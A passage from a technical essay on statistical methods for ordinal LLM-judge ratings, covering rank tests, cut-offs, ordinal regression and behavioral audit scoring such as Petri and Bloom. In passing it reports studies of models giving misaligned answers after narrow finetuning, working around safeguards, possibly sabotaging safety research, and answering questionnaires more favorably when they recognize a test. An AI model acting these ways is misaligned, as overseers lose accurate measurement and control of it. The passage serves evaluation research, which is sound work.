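| Medium model | 41.9 | 58.1 | 16.1 |
| Large model | 73.4 | 86.0 | 12.7 |

The medium model appears to benefit most because more responses are close to it in quality, so the same improvement moves it past more of them.

The aligned rank transform (ART) tries to prevent this by removing the other effects before ranking. Wobbrock, Elkin and colleagues, in *ARTool*, describe the procedure and provide software for it. To test for a difference between models, it first calculates for each score

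aligned score = score − mean of its cell + (mean of its model − overall mean)

where a cell is one combination of model and instruction. It then ranks the aligned scores, runs an analysis of variance on the ranks and keeps only the result for the model. The instruction and the interaction each need their own alignment and ranking.

Alignment uses means and subtraction, so it assumes interval data, and it can change the order of the original scores. In an example from the *ARTool* page, a score of 12 is in a cell with a mean of 15.5, and a score of 8 is in a cell with a mean of 9. Aligning for the first factor changes the 12 to −2.5 and the 8 to −2, so the 8 gets the higher rank.

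### The case against the aligned rank transform

ART is popular in human-computer interaction research. The 60 hybrid tests that Syiem and Velloso counted all used ART, and Google Scholar lists about 680 citations of the original ARTool paper in 2025. The main evidence for ART's reliability comes from simulations. In *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (2021), Elkin and colleagues found that their version of ART for comparing pairs of conditions gave false positives 5.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the t-test, and had much greater power. They excluded the Cauchy distribution, where ART failed badly because of extreme outliers.

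Tsandilas and Casiez reach the opposite conclusion and recommend abandoning ART. They point out that the 2021 simulations measured false positives only when no factor had any effect, and didn't include discrete data. In their own simulations, with 5,000 runs per setting, a strong effect of one factor on skewed data pushed ART's false positive rate for the other factor toward 100%.

They also simulated single ratings with 5, 7 and 11 levels. Ordinary analysis of variance and the plain rank transform both kept the false positive rate for single factors close to 5%. ART's rate was too high and rose with the sample size, even when neither factor had an effect. The problem was milder when a different group of people rated each condition and the cutpoints were evenly spaced. For pass-or-fail data in a three-factor design, ART's false positive rate was 20–23% when 46% of responses passed and 69–78%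 when 6% passed, while the rate for analysis of variance stayed between 4% and 6%.

Lüpsen (2016) had already warned about this in *The Aligned Rank Transform and discrete Variables*. The problem arises because alignment breaks ties. Suppose most responses in two cells for the same model get a 5, and the cell means are 4.60 and 4.61. Subtracting the means turns the 5s into 0.40 and 0.39, so every 5 in the first cell ranks above every 5 in the second, and a difference of 0.01 in the means becomes a large difference in rank.

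The choice of method has affected published findings. In a 2023 study, 38 people saw either their own hand or a partner's from two perspectives and rated from 1 to 5 how much it felt like their own. With ART, there was a significant effect of perspective (p = 0.002 in the reanalysis) and a significant interaction (p = 0.015). Analysis of variance and two other rank methods gave p-values of at least 0.20 for perspective and 0.78 for the interaction, and ordered probit models gave results consistent with these. All the methods led to the same conclusions in another reanalysis, which used averages over four survey questions.

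ART's developers appear not to have published a reply. The *ARTool* page, last updated in October 2024, still describes the method's error rates as appropriate. The simulations on discrete data are convincing enough to rule ART out for LLM ratings, which have few distinct values and many ties, and often number in the thousands.

Tsandilas and Casiez prefer parametric models where possible, but suggest the inverse normal transform as a general-purpose rank method. It converts ranks to the values expected from a normal distribution, which reduces the distortion of interactions but doesn't eliminate it. In one invented dataset with two strong main effects, ordinary analysis of variance and four rank methods all gave p-values below 0.01 for an interaction, but an ordered probit model showed no support for it.

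Some interactions do not depend on how the scores are spaced. If an instruction helps one model and harms another, no order-preserving relabeling of the scores can make the two effects equal. If it helps both but seems to help one more than the other, a different spacing may remove the difference.

### Clustered scores and repeated ratings

Relabeling the scores does not change the result of a rank test, but a judge that gives the same score to two different levels of quality can change it. Suppose a more lenient judge in the running example gives a 5 to every response that deserved a 4 or a 5 and scores the rest as before. Ties rise from 23% to 45% of pairs, and A's probability of superiority falls from 0.527 to 0.457. B is now significantly ahead (z = −3.9), because the merged scores hide the fact that A had more 5s. A tie correction adjusts the standard error but cannot recover the distinction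 between 4s and 5s.

Repeated ratings of the same response are not independent. If a judge rates each of a model's 1,000 responses five times and gives a response the same score every time, the extra 4,000 ratings add no information. Treating all 5,000 as independent in a Mann–Whitney test would still raise z from 2.2 to 4.9. Different responses to the same prompt are not independent either, since a hard prompt may lower all of their scores.

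An analyst can reduce an odd number of repeated ratings to their median before testing. When each prompt has several responses, a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts keeps related ratings together. It repeatedly draws prompts with replacement, recalculates the probability of superiority each time, and uses the standard deviation of the results as the standard error of that probability.

### When three models form a cycle

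With more than two models, pairwise rank comparisons may not produce a ranking at all. The following invented models show how:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Model P | 3 on every response |
| Model Q | 4 on 60% of responses, 1 on 40% |
| Model R | 5 on 40% of responses, 2 on 60% |

Q outscores P whenever Q gets a 4, which is 60% of the time. P outscores R whenever R gets a 2, also 60% of the time. R outscores Q whenever R gets a 5 (40%), or when R gets a 2 and Q gets a 1 (0.6 × 0.4 = 24%), for a total of 64%. So Q usually beats P, P usually beats R, and R usually beats Q. More data would not remove this cycle, because it comes from the distributions themselves.

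*Ordinal data, metadata, and models* explains why comparing averages cannot produce cycles. Under mild mathematical conditions, a consistent ordering of all possible distributions must come from a single number for each distribution, such as its mean. The probability of superiority is instead defined for a pair of distributions, so results for different pairs can be inconsistent. Cycles cannot occur if one model in every pair stochastically dominates the other.

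Ranking all three models' responses together produces an order, but the order depends on which models are included. With equal numbers of responses, R has the highest average rank, followed by P and then Q. If the evaluator drops Q, P ranks above R.

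## Cut-offs, averages and questionnaires in behavioral evaluations

Evaluators can avoid the cycle between models P, Q and R by choosing a cut-off and comparing the share of each model's responses that score at or above it. This always produces a consistent order, but the order depends on the cut-off. P leads with a cut-off of 3, Q with 4 and R with 5.

Behavioral evaluations use both cut-offs and averages to turn judge scores into a headline result, as these four examples show:

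| Evaluation | What the judge rates | Scale | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Alignment and coherence of an answer | 0–100 for each | Share of coherent answers with alignment below 30 |
| Persona vectors | How strongly an answer expresses a trait | 0–100 | Mean |
| Petri | Up to 38 aspects of a transcript | 1–10 | Mean for each aspect |
| Bloom | Presence of one behavior in a transcript | 1–10 | Share scoring 7 or more, with the mean also available |

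Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and used a judge's average trait score to measure how a model's behavior changed.

### Below 30 and above 50

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Later studies have largely kept their scoring rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if an LLM judge rates its alignment with human values below 30 and its coherence above 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

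The alignment prompt in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes only the two ends of the scale, 0 for completely misaligned and 100 for perfectly aligned. It does not define a score of 30, so the cut-off at 30 is not tied to any description of what that score means.

Studies also differ in which answers they count as evidence of broad misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a third condition: the answer must fall outside the subject of the training data. Otherwise, a model trained on risky financial advice could count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it when someone asks how to make money quickly.

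A coherence cut-off also changes the denominator of a misalignment rate. *Position* (2026) tested whether harmless training data can also produce emergent misalignment. It trained models on unusual but non-malicious preferences and collected 150 answers to each of eight questions. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88%), and after training on scatological ones, 47 of 1,039 were (4.52%). As shares of all 1,200 answers, the rates are 4.5% and 3.9%, so more than half of the original gap comes from the difference in how many answers passed the cut-off.

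Some researchers add another cut-off. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that predicts the misalignment rate from a model's internal activity during training. They labeled a saved version of a model "dangerous" if more than 6% of its valid answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, and both figures depend on the 6% cut-off.

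By that standard, the aesthetic model in *Position* would be labeled safe, but two more misaligned answers would change the label to dangerous. Even if all its answers were independent, the 95% interval for its rate of misaligned answers would run from about 4.4% to 7.4%. The comparison is only illustrative because the two studies used different judges.

The rule also relies on equal steps when the score it is applied to is an average. In *Position*, the alignment score is an expected score, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If a judge gives "20" a probability of 60% and "50" a probability of 40%, the expected score is 32, so the answer doesn't count as misaligned, even though the judge was more likely than not to score it below 30. Adding up the probabilities of all scores below 30 would avoid the averaging and count this answer as 0.6 of a misaligned one.

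### Petri's averages

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models on 181 scenarios. Each of two auditor models ran every scenario once with each target model, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. A target model's headline result on a dimension, such as deception of the user, is the mean of its 1,086 scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each scenario contributes six of these scores, so they are far from 1,086 independent observations.

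When a user repeats a scenario, the mean is the default way to combine the scores. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the median, mode and maximum as alternatives, and the choice can change the result a lot. If five runs score 1, 1, 1, 8 and 9, the mean is 4, the median and mode are 1, and the maximum is 9.

The maximum uses only the order of the scores and is useful for checking whether a model ever does something. But it tends to rise with the number of runs. A behavior that appears in 10% of runs will appear at least once in 41% of sets of five runs and 65% of sets of ten. Maxima are therefore comparable only between models with the same number of runs.

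A similar choice arises within a single run, because Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach, which creates a new branch. The judge reads every branch before it scores the transcript. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) builds on Petri to test whether models sabotage safety research, and reports results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over branches. If a model misbehaves in the first of three branches but not in the others, the three results are 0, 1 and one third.

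Counting a flag on any branch makes false positives more likely. Souly and colleagues used this measure for sabotage, and every flagged transcript in the sample they read was a false positive. Their conclusion that they found no sabotage therefore rests on human review, since the judge's rate alone would have suggested that there was some.

### Bloom's cut-off of 7

Gupta and colleagues, who introduced Bloom, defined the elicitation rate as the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model writes a new rubric for each behavior, with descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Keeping the cut-off at 7 splits the 5–7 band, so a transcript scoring 7 counts as showing the behavior and one scoring 6 does not, even though the rubric describes both scores identically. With these rubrics, 5 or 8 would be a better cut-off.

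The result also depends on whether the evaluator averages repeated runs before or after applying the cut-off. In the example with scores of 1, 1, 1, 8 and 9, the behavior appears in 40% of runs. The average is 4, which is below the cut-off of 7, so applying the cut-off to the average would record no behavior. Such scenarios are common enough to matter. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, those with average scores in the middle of the scale varied the most, because small differences in the conversation could change whether the model showed the behavior.

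### What a cut-off assumes and what it costs

The share of responses that reach a cut-off does not rely on equal steps between ratings, because it depends only on which scores are at or above the cut-off. If the labels 1 to 5 are changed to 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, a cut-off of 4 becomes 16, and the same responses pass.

The share of responses that pass a cut-off is itself an average, with each passing response scored 1 and every other response scored 0. In the formula for the difference between two means, this scoring puts all the weight on the step at the cut-off. A cut-off therefore replaces the assumption of equal steps with the value judgment that differences among passing responses, or among failing ones, don't matter.

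Reducing ratings to pass or fail makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose quality is normally distributed and one model is slightly better than another. If half of the responses pass, an evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many responses to detect the difference as they would if they measured quality directly. They need 2.9 times as many if only 10% pass, and 4.5 times as many if only 5% pass. An ordinal analysis of five equally common scores would need only 1.1 times as many as direct measurement.

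A cut-off also makes results sensitive to scores near it. If a judge wavers between 6 and 7 on a transcript, the score that enters the average changes by one point, but an elicitation rate counts the transcript either fully or not at all. Gupta and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.1's scores with their own labels on 40 transcripts and found the best agreement in the lowest and highest ranges, which is reassuring for clear cases. They also found that GPT-5's scores for the same transcript varied much more between repeats than Claude models' scores did, so elicitation rates based on GPT-5's scores may be less stable.

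The choice of cut-off can change the elicitation rate even when the judge is consistent. In one test, a model had instructions never to express worry about AI safety to anyone claiming to work at Anthropic. According to Bloom's summary, 60% of the transcripts scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9. The elicitation rate is therefore 24% with a cut-off of 7 but would be 40% with a cut-off of 4.

### Models A and B at every cut-off

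The running example shows how much freedom the choice of cut-off gives an analyst:

| Responses scoring | Model A | Model B | B's lead in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90% | 98% | 8 (6 to 10) |
| 3 or more | 80% | 90% | 10 (7 to 13) |
| 4 or more | 60% | 65% | 5 (1 to 9) |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | −20 (−24 to −16) |

All four differences are statistically significant, three in favor of B and one in favor of A. B's developer could truthfully report that its model gives more correct and useful answers (65% against 60%). A's developer could reply, also truthfully, that its model gives twice as many fully correct, complete and clear answers (40% against 20%). A critic of A could count scores of 1 and 2 as failures and point out that A fails twice as often (20% against 10%).

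The table contains everything in the original ratings except which response got which score, and reading it requires no assumptions about the size of the steps between scores. For a scale from 0 to 100, a curve can show the same information, with the cut-off on the horizontal axis and the share of responses that reach it on the vertical axis. If the two models' curves cross, the reader can see where and decide which side of the crossing matters more. Evaluators should publish this table or curve by default, since it takes almost no extra work.

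Some decisions still require a cut-off. A company that will release a model only if enough of its answers are usable needs to know what share of them reach the cut-off, which it should choose before seeing the results. It can base that choice on the rubric. In the helpfulness rubric, a 3 means that the user must correct or complete the answer and a 4 means that it is correct and useful, so 4 is the natural cut-off for a service whose users can't check the answers.

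Fixing the cut-off in advance also limits false alarms. Two identical models will differ significantly at any one cut-off about 5% of the time, but an analyst who tries all four and reports the most significant result is more likely to find a difference. If we correct for four tests by requiring a p-value below 0.0125, B's lead at 4 or more (p = 0.02) is no longer significant, while the other three differences remain significant by a wide margin.

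A pilot sample can help the analyst choose a cut-off, provided that the analyst leaves it out of the final result. Similarly, Nghiem and colleagues set their 6% line using one group of training datasets and tested their monitor on others. Even with a fixed cut-off, a judge may rank responses well but give too many of them a passing score, so the analyst also needs to check its scores against human ratings.

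### When most scores are 1

Serious misbehavior is rare in most current models, so audit scores cluster at the bottom of the scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports average scores of about 1.4 for misaligned behavior, 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for compliance with deception, on a scale from 1 to 10.

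An average this close to the minimum mixes two quantities. If p is the share of transcripts that score above 1, and s is the average number of points by which those transcripts exceed 1, then

average score = 1 + p × s

An average of 1.05 could mean that 5% of transcripts scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or that about one transcript in 180 scored 10 and the rest scored 1. Two models can therefore have the same average even though they are very different from a safety point of view.

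The following invented models J and K have 1,000 transcripts each:

| | Scores | Average | Share above 1 | Median score of those | Share at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 920 at 1, 60 at 2, 20 at 3 | 1.10 | 8.0% | 2 | 0% |
| Model K | 988 at 1, 4 at 8, 8 at 10 | 1.10 | 1.2% | 10 | 1.2% |

J often does something slightly wrong, while K rarely does anything wrong but is almost always extreme when it does. A two-part summary reports how often the behavior occurs and how severe it is when it does. Neither part requires equal steps between ratings if the evaluator describes severity with a median or the share above a higher cut-off.

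Anthropic describes higher Petri averages as implying "a greater prevalence of the measured traits", but a higher average can also come from greater severity at the same prevalence. The distinction matters more when averages support a public claim, as in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which calls it Anthropic's "most aligned model to date" on its automated audit because it scored better than earlier models. A reader would learn more from knowing whether the new model misbehaves less often, less severely or both.

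The severity half of the summary is usually based on few cases. K's median comes from 12 transcripts, and the 95% interval for its frequency runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. People can read that many transcripts in full, and they should do so when the behavior is rare and serious.

Finding no cases of a behavior doesn't show that it never happens. If none of 362 independent transcripts contains it, the true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 0.8%. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safeguards or did something similar in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If audit scenarios elicited this behavior no more often than ordinary use does, 362 transcripts would have less than a 4% chance of containing even one case.

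Auditors therefore write scenarios that invite misbehavior, so the frequency depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic warns that this makes Petri's absolute values largely arbitrary. Suppose only 20 of the 181 scenarios give a model an opportunity to deceive, and it scores 6 on those and 1 on the rest. Its average is 1.55. If 40 of the 181 scenarios gave it that opportunity, the same model would average 2.10.

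Comparing models on the same scenarios helps, but the size of the gap between them still depends on the mix of scenarios. A model that scored 1 everywhere would be 0.55 points better in the first case and 1.10 in the second. The ranking can also change if one model scores worse on deception scenarios and another on scenarios that test cooperation with misuse. Reporting frequency and severity separately for each type of scenario avoids most of this problem.

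### Questionnaires answered by models

Some researchers ask models to describe themselves instead of using a judge. They take a personality or attitude questionnaire written for people, ask the model to rate its agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and add up the ratings. Unlike most LLM ratings, which are single items, the total is a Likert scale.

Summing the ratings treats every point as equal, so moving from 4 to 5 on "I enjoy parties" counts as much as moving from 2 to 3 on "I start conversations". It also assumes that both statements measure the same trait. Psychologists support this assumption for people by showing that those who agree with one statement tend to agree with the other. Running one model 1,000 times with the same prompt can't replace asking 1,000 people, because the model's answers vary only by chance, not between respondents.

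Another assumption is that the respondent has no general habit that affects the answers. Questionnaires often guard against a habit of agreeing by including reversed statements, such as "I avoid crowds" in a test of extraversion. The analyst subtracts the answers to these from 6, so that strong disagreement counts as 5. Suppose a respondent's unbiased answer to all ten statements of a balanced questionnaire is 3:

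| | Five ordinary statements | Five reversed statements, after subtraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Agrees by one point too much | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Answers one point too favorably | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Reversed statements cancel out a habit of agreeing, but they do nothing about a habit of giving the answer that makes a good impression.

Two studies from 2024 looked for such habits in models. Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues changed survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers, such as reordering the options, and tested nine models. The models generally did not shift as people do, and they reacted to changes that don't significantly affect people, such as typos. An analyst therefore can't assume that corrections designed for human respondents will work on models.

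Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found that models described themselves more favorably on a personality questionnaire when they saw more of its questions at once, which makes the test easier to recognize. GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, and Llama 3's by 0.98. Reversing the statements reduced the effect but did not remove it, as we would expect if the models were choosing favorable answers and not merely agreeing with the statements.

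Tests suggest that newer models answer questionnaires more consistently, but do not show that their answers are accurate. In 2025, Pengrui Han and colleagues reported that training models to follow instructions made their descriptions of their own personalities more stable, but that these descriptions did not reliably predict how the models behaved in tasks. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behavior.

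Anthropic found a similar gap when it interviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances and asked it to rate its own sentiment. The ratings were highly consistent across repeated interviews, but the most common concern in the model's answers was that its self-reports might not be valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. Repeating the interview can't settle this, because a trained habit would also produce consistent answers.

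Researchers who use questionnaires should report the answers to each statement as well as the total. *Section 8*, an outside summary of an appendix to an Anthropic system card, covers self-rated sentiment on 18 topics for seven versions of Claude. Most ratings fell between 3 and 5. The lowest were for being retired and for having no say in the design of successors, which a single total for each version would not have shown.

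## Ordinal regression for judge scores

The table comparing models A and B at every cut-off doesn't assume anything about the size of the steps between scores, but it can't show how much of a difference between two models comes from harder prompts, a stricter judge or longer responses. Ordinal regression can separate these influences. It predicts the probability of each score instead of a mean. Its most common form, the cumulative model, uses the latent scale and cutpoints from the first section.

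### From a latent score to five probabilities

The cumulative model gives each response a location φ on the latent scale. The judge registers φ plus a random error, and the score depends on which cutpoints the result falls between. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, then

logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ

where c_j is the cutpoint between scores j and j + 1. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], a different use of the word from a language model's token logits. Solving for the probability gives 1 / [1 + exp(φ − c_j)]. This is the chance of score j or lower, so the chance of one particular score comes from a subtraction:

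P(score = j) = P(score ≤ j) − P(score ≤ j − 1)

In the running example, φ is one number for each model, and the random error covers the variation in quality among that model's responses as well as any inconsistency in the judge. The latent scale has no natural zero, so we can set φ to 0 for model B. B's cumulative shares of 2%, 10%, 35% and 80% then put the cutpoints at −3.89, −2.20, −0.62 and 1.39. Suppose an improved version of B has a φ of 1. Its chance of a 4 or lower is 59.5% and its chance of a 3 or lower is 16.5%, which leaves 43.0% for a 4. The other scores follow in the same way:

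| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (φ = 0) | 2.0% | 8.0% | 25.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Improved B (φ = 1) | 0.7% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 43.0% | 40.5% |

The probit version assumes normal errors, so P(score ≤ j) = Φ(c_j − φ). The two versions usually fit about equally well, but their estimates are in different units. When Syiem and Velloso applied both to one comparison from a virtual reality study, the logit estimate was −1.20 and the probit estimate was −0.68.

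Adjacent-category and sequential models are less common. An adjacent-category model predicts the choice between neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4. A sequential model predicts whether someone who has reached one step will go on to the next, so it suits outcomes that people reach one step at a time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) has such an outcome, the furthest step of a procedure that each novice completed with or without an LLM. The study used a cumulative logit model, which is also reasonable.

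### Proportional odds

The improved version of B has the same advantage at every cutpoint. Its odds of scoring 2 or more are 2.72 times B's, and so are its odds of scoring 5. The reason is that c_j cancels when we subtract one logit from the other:

(c_j − φ_B) − (c_j − φ_A) = φ_A − φ_B

This property gives the standard cumulative logit model its other name, the proportional odds model. The real data for A and B are nowhere near proportional:

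| Score | Odds of this score or higher, A | Odds of this score or higher, B | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | 49.00 | 0.18 | −1.69 (−2.18 to −1.21) |
| 3 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 0.44 | −0.81 (−1.07 to −0.55) |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.86 | 0.81 | −0.21 (−0.39 to −0.03) |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 2.67 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.18) |

A proportional odds model has to replace these four numbers with one. Its maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible, is 0.18 in A's favor, an odds ratio of 1.2 (p = 0.03). The p-value matches the Mann–Whitney test's because that test is for the same single effect. But the model predicts that A gets fives on 32% of its responses and B on 28%, when the actual figures are 40% and 20%. It also predicts about the same share of ones for A and B, although A has five times as many as B.

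Syiem and Velloso recommend checking the assumption, for example with the Brant test, which compares the effects at different cutpoints. With thousands of judge ratings, the test will detect departures too small to matter, so analysts should also look at the four effects. Here they differ greatly in size and even in sign.

One remedy is a partial proportional odds model, which lets some effects vary across cutpoints. If the analysis only compares A and B, the model would use four effects to reproduce four differences exactly, so it would only restate the cut-off table in log odds. It is more useful when the analysis includes other predictors whose effects are proportional.

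### Letting the spread differ

A more economical remedy gives each model its own spread, σ, on the latent scale:

P(score ≤ j) = Φ[(c_j − φ) / σ]

We can estimate this roughly by hand. We set B's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. B's cumulative shares then put the cutpoints at −2.05, −1.28, −0.39 and 0.84 on a normal curve. A's shares of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% correspond to −1.28, −0.84, −0.25 and 0.25. If the model is right, A's four values equal (c_j − φ_A) / σ_A, so they lie on a straight line when plotted against B's. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.537 and an intercept of −0.144. A's standard deviation is therefore 1 / 0.537, or 1.9 times B's, and its mean is higher than B's by 0.144 / 0.537, or 0.27 B standard deviations.

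This is an illustration and not a maximum-likelihood fit, which would give more weight to the shares that the data pin down best. Even so, it describes A much better than the proportional odds model does:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, actual ratings | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| A, proportional odds | 5% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 32% |
| A, unequal spread | 11% | 10% | 16% | 26% | 38% |
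| B, actual ratings | 2% | 8% | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| B, proportional odds | 6% | 10% | 23% | 32% | 28% |

The unequal-spread model matches B exactly, because its cutpoints come from B's ratings.

A's lead of 0.27 is much less secure than the difference in spread. Both latent means, 0 and 0.27, lie between the third and fourth cutpoints, where the judge gives a 4. The ratings alone can't show which mean is higher, so the ordering depends on the assumption that latent scores are normally distributed.

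The analyst chooses that shape. Christensen explains in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* that the formula connecting probabilities to the latent scale is an assumption about how the latent quantity is distributed, and his software offers both skewed and symmetric distributions. If we repeat the calculation with a right-skewed curve (the Gumbel distribution), A's mean is ahead of B's by 0.47 of B's standard deviation. With the left-skewed version, the lead is only 0.03, and this version reproduces A's cumulative shares most closely.

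The sign of the difference in means can change too. Stretching the bottom of the normal scale with −exp(−x/2), the transformation applied earlier to models D and F, leaves every predicted probability the same but gives A a mean of −1.35 and B a mean of −1.13, which puts B ahead. The ordinal model therefore does not determine which of the two is better, but it shows that A is about twice as variable as B.

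### Prompts, judges and length

The main practical advantage of regression is that φ can be a sum of several effects:

φ = model + judge + prompt + b × length

The model effect then compares models at the same response length, on the same prompts and with the same judge. Katoch and colleagues consider item effects, judge effects and freely spaced cutpoints the minimum for ranking models from ordinal scores.

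The prompt effect also prevents false precision. As with rank tests, responses to the same prompt are not independent, so a mixed model gives all ratings of one prompt a shared term. The model assumes these terms come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data.

The dependence can be very strong. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four language models on 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed, so attempts after the first added little information. Ordinal ratings can behave similarly. Syiem and Velloso reanalyzed a study in which 30 people each rated the physical demand of three exercise setups. On the latent scale, the standard deviation between people was 1.37, versus 1 for the remaining variation, so differences between people accounted for 65% of the latent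 variance.

A term shared by ratings of the same prompt can make a comparison more or less precise. If two models answer the same prompts, the term removes differences in prompt difficulty that affect both, so the difference between the models is estimated more precisely. If each model answers its own prompts, one may have received easier prompts by chance, and the term correctly widens the interval. When a judge rates the same response several times, the response also needs its own term. Models A and B have only one rating per prompt, so their data can't separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation.

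A longer response may be better because it is more thorough, in which case adjusting for length removes a real advantage. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, connect human and LLM ratings through an ordered logit model in which features such as length can shift the judge's latent score away from the human one. They point out that removing a judge's preference for a feature that people also value could make the judge agree with people less. A length effect in the judge's scores is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bias.

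The ordinal model should also be fitted to the original ratings. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compares answers from LLMs with answers from human therapists. It subtracts one rating from the other and fits an ordinal mixed model to the differences, which run from −4 to 4. Subtracting treats a 5 against a 4 the same as a 2 against a 1, so the analysis assumes equal steps between ratings before the ordinal model is fitted. Fitting the raw ratings, with one effect for the source of the answer and another for the participant, would avoid that assumption.

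### Checking the judge and the models together

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed this approach for LLM judges. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it through a fictional researcher, Florence, who grades 100 responses from 1 to 10 and then has an LLM judge grade the same ones. All the data are simulated, so the examples show how to use the statistical models but provide no evidence about how real judges behave.

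The first model asks whether the judge and Florence use the scale differently:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, so the judge's latent scores differ from hers by 2β₁. In the simulation, the difference is negative and its 95% interval excludes zero, so the judge is stricter. Florence also fits a version without the grader effect and checks which version would better predict new ratings.

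Next she adds an effect for which of two LLMs wrote the response. Both LLMs now answer the same 50 questions, and a single analysis shows that one LLM outperforms the other and that the judge is stricter than Florence. Neither this regression nor the previous one includes an effect for the question, even though every question receives four grades. Dubois and colleagues introduce question effects only in a later example, but a real analysis should include them from the start.

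To test for self-preference, Florence adds a second judge. Each judge now comes from the same model family as one of the LLMs, and the regression includes a separate effect for every combination of grader and LLM. In the simulation, each judge appears to favor its own family, but the intervals partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say more data would be needed.

It is easy to compare the wrong effects here. A judge may score its own family's LLM higher than the other because that LLM is better, or higher than the other judge does because it is more lenient in general. The relevant quantity is a difference between differences, as in this invented example of average latent scores:

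| Grader | LLM from family 1 | LLM from family 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Judge from family 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Human | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The judges' differences are 0.6 apart, which neither general leniency nor a real gap between the LLMs can explain. The two judges' scores alone can't show which judge is biased, but compared with the human ratings, each appears to favor its own family by 0.3. Calculating an interval for this comparison directly is much better than checking whether the intervals of two separate effects overlap.

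The same kind of model can explain poor agreement between graders. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests serious disagreement, but it rises substantially after Florence subtracts each grader's overall tendency to score high or low. The graders differed mostly in how generous they were and agreed much better about which responses deserved higher scores.

### What cutpoints reveal about a rubric

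The estimated cutpoints show how a grader uses the scale. The distance between two neighboring cutpoints is the range of latent quality that receives a single score. In Florence's simulated data, these distances are 0.6 to 1.1 near the ends of the scale and 1.5 to 1.8 in the upper middle, where Dubois and colleagues suggest adding categories.

The paper's table lists ten cutpoints, but a scale from 1 to 10 has only nine. The table labels the first cutpoint as the boundary between 0 and 1, whereas the paper's formula makes it the boundary between 1 and 2. The score with the widest range is therefore 6 under the table's labels and 7 under the formula. Anyone using these ranges to revise a rubric should first check how the software numbers the cutpoints.

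A score may cover a wide range of quality because the rubric combines two levels that it should separate, or because the grader avoids the neighboring scores. Reading some of the responses in that range is the quickest way to find out. The top and bottom scores have no outer cutpoint, so the distances between cutpoints can't show how much quality a 5 covers on a five-point scale. This makes the distances less useful for judges whose scores cluster at the top, and the position of the last cutpoint is more informative for them. If it lies well below the typical response, most responses will get the top score.

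Christensen's software can also force the cutpoints to be equally spaced, so that the model estimates only the first cutpoint and the distance between neighboring ones. Comparing this fit with an unrestricted one tests whether the spacing is equal. The result depends on the assumed latent distribution, because stretching the latent scale unevenly would change the spacing.

### Reporting probabilities

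Few readers will know how large a difference of 0.68 on a latent scale is. An odds ratio is more familiar but easy to misread. Syiem and Velloso convert their logit estimate of −1.20 into an odds ratio of 0.30, which means that the odds of reporting higher demand are 70% lower in one group. They describe people in that group as 70% less likely to report higher demand, but the change in probability depends on where it starts. A probability of 50% would fall to 23%, but a probability of 90% would fall only to 73%.

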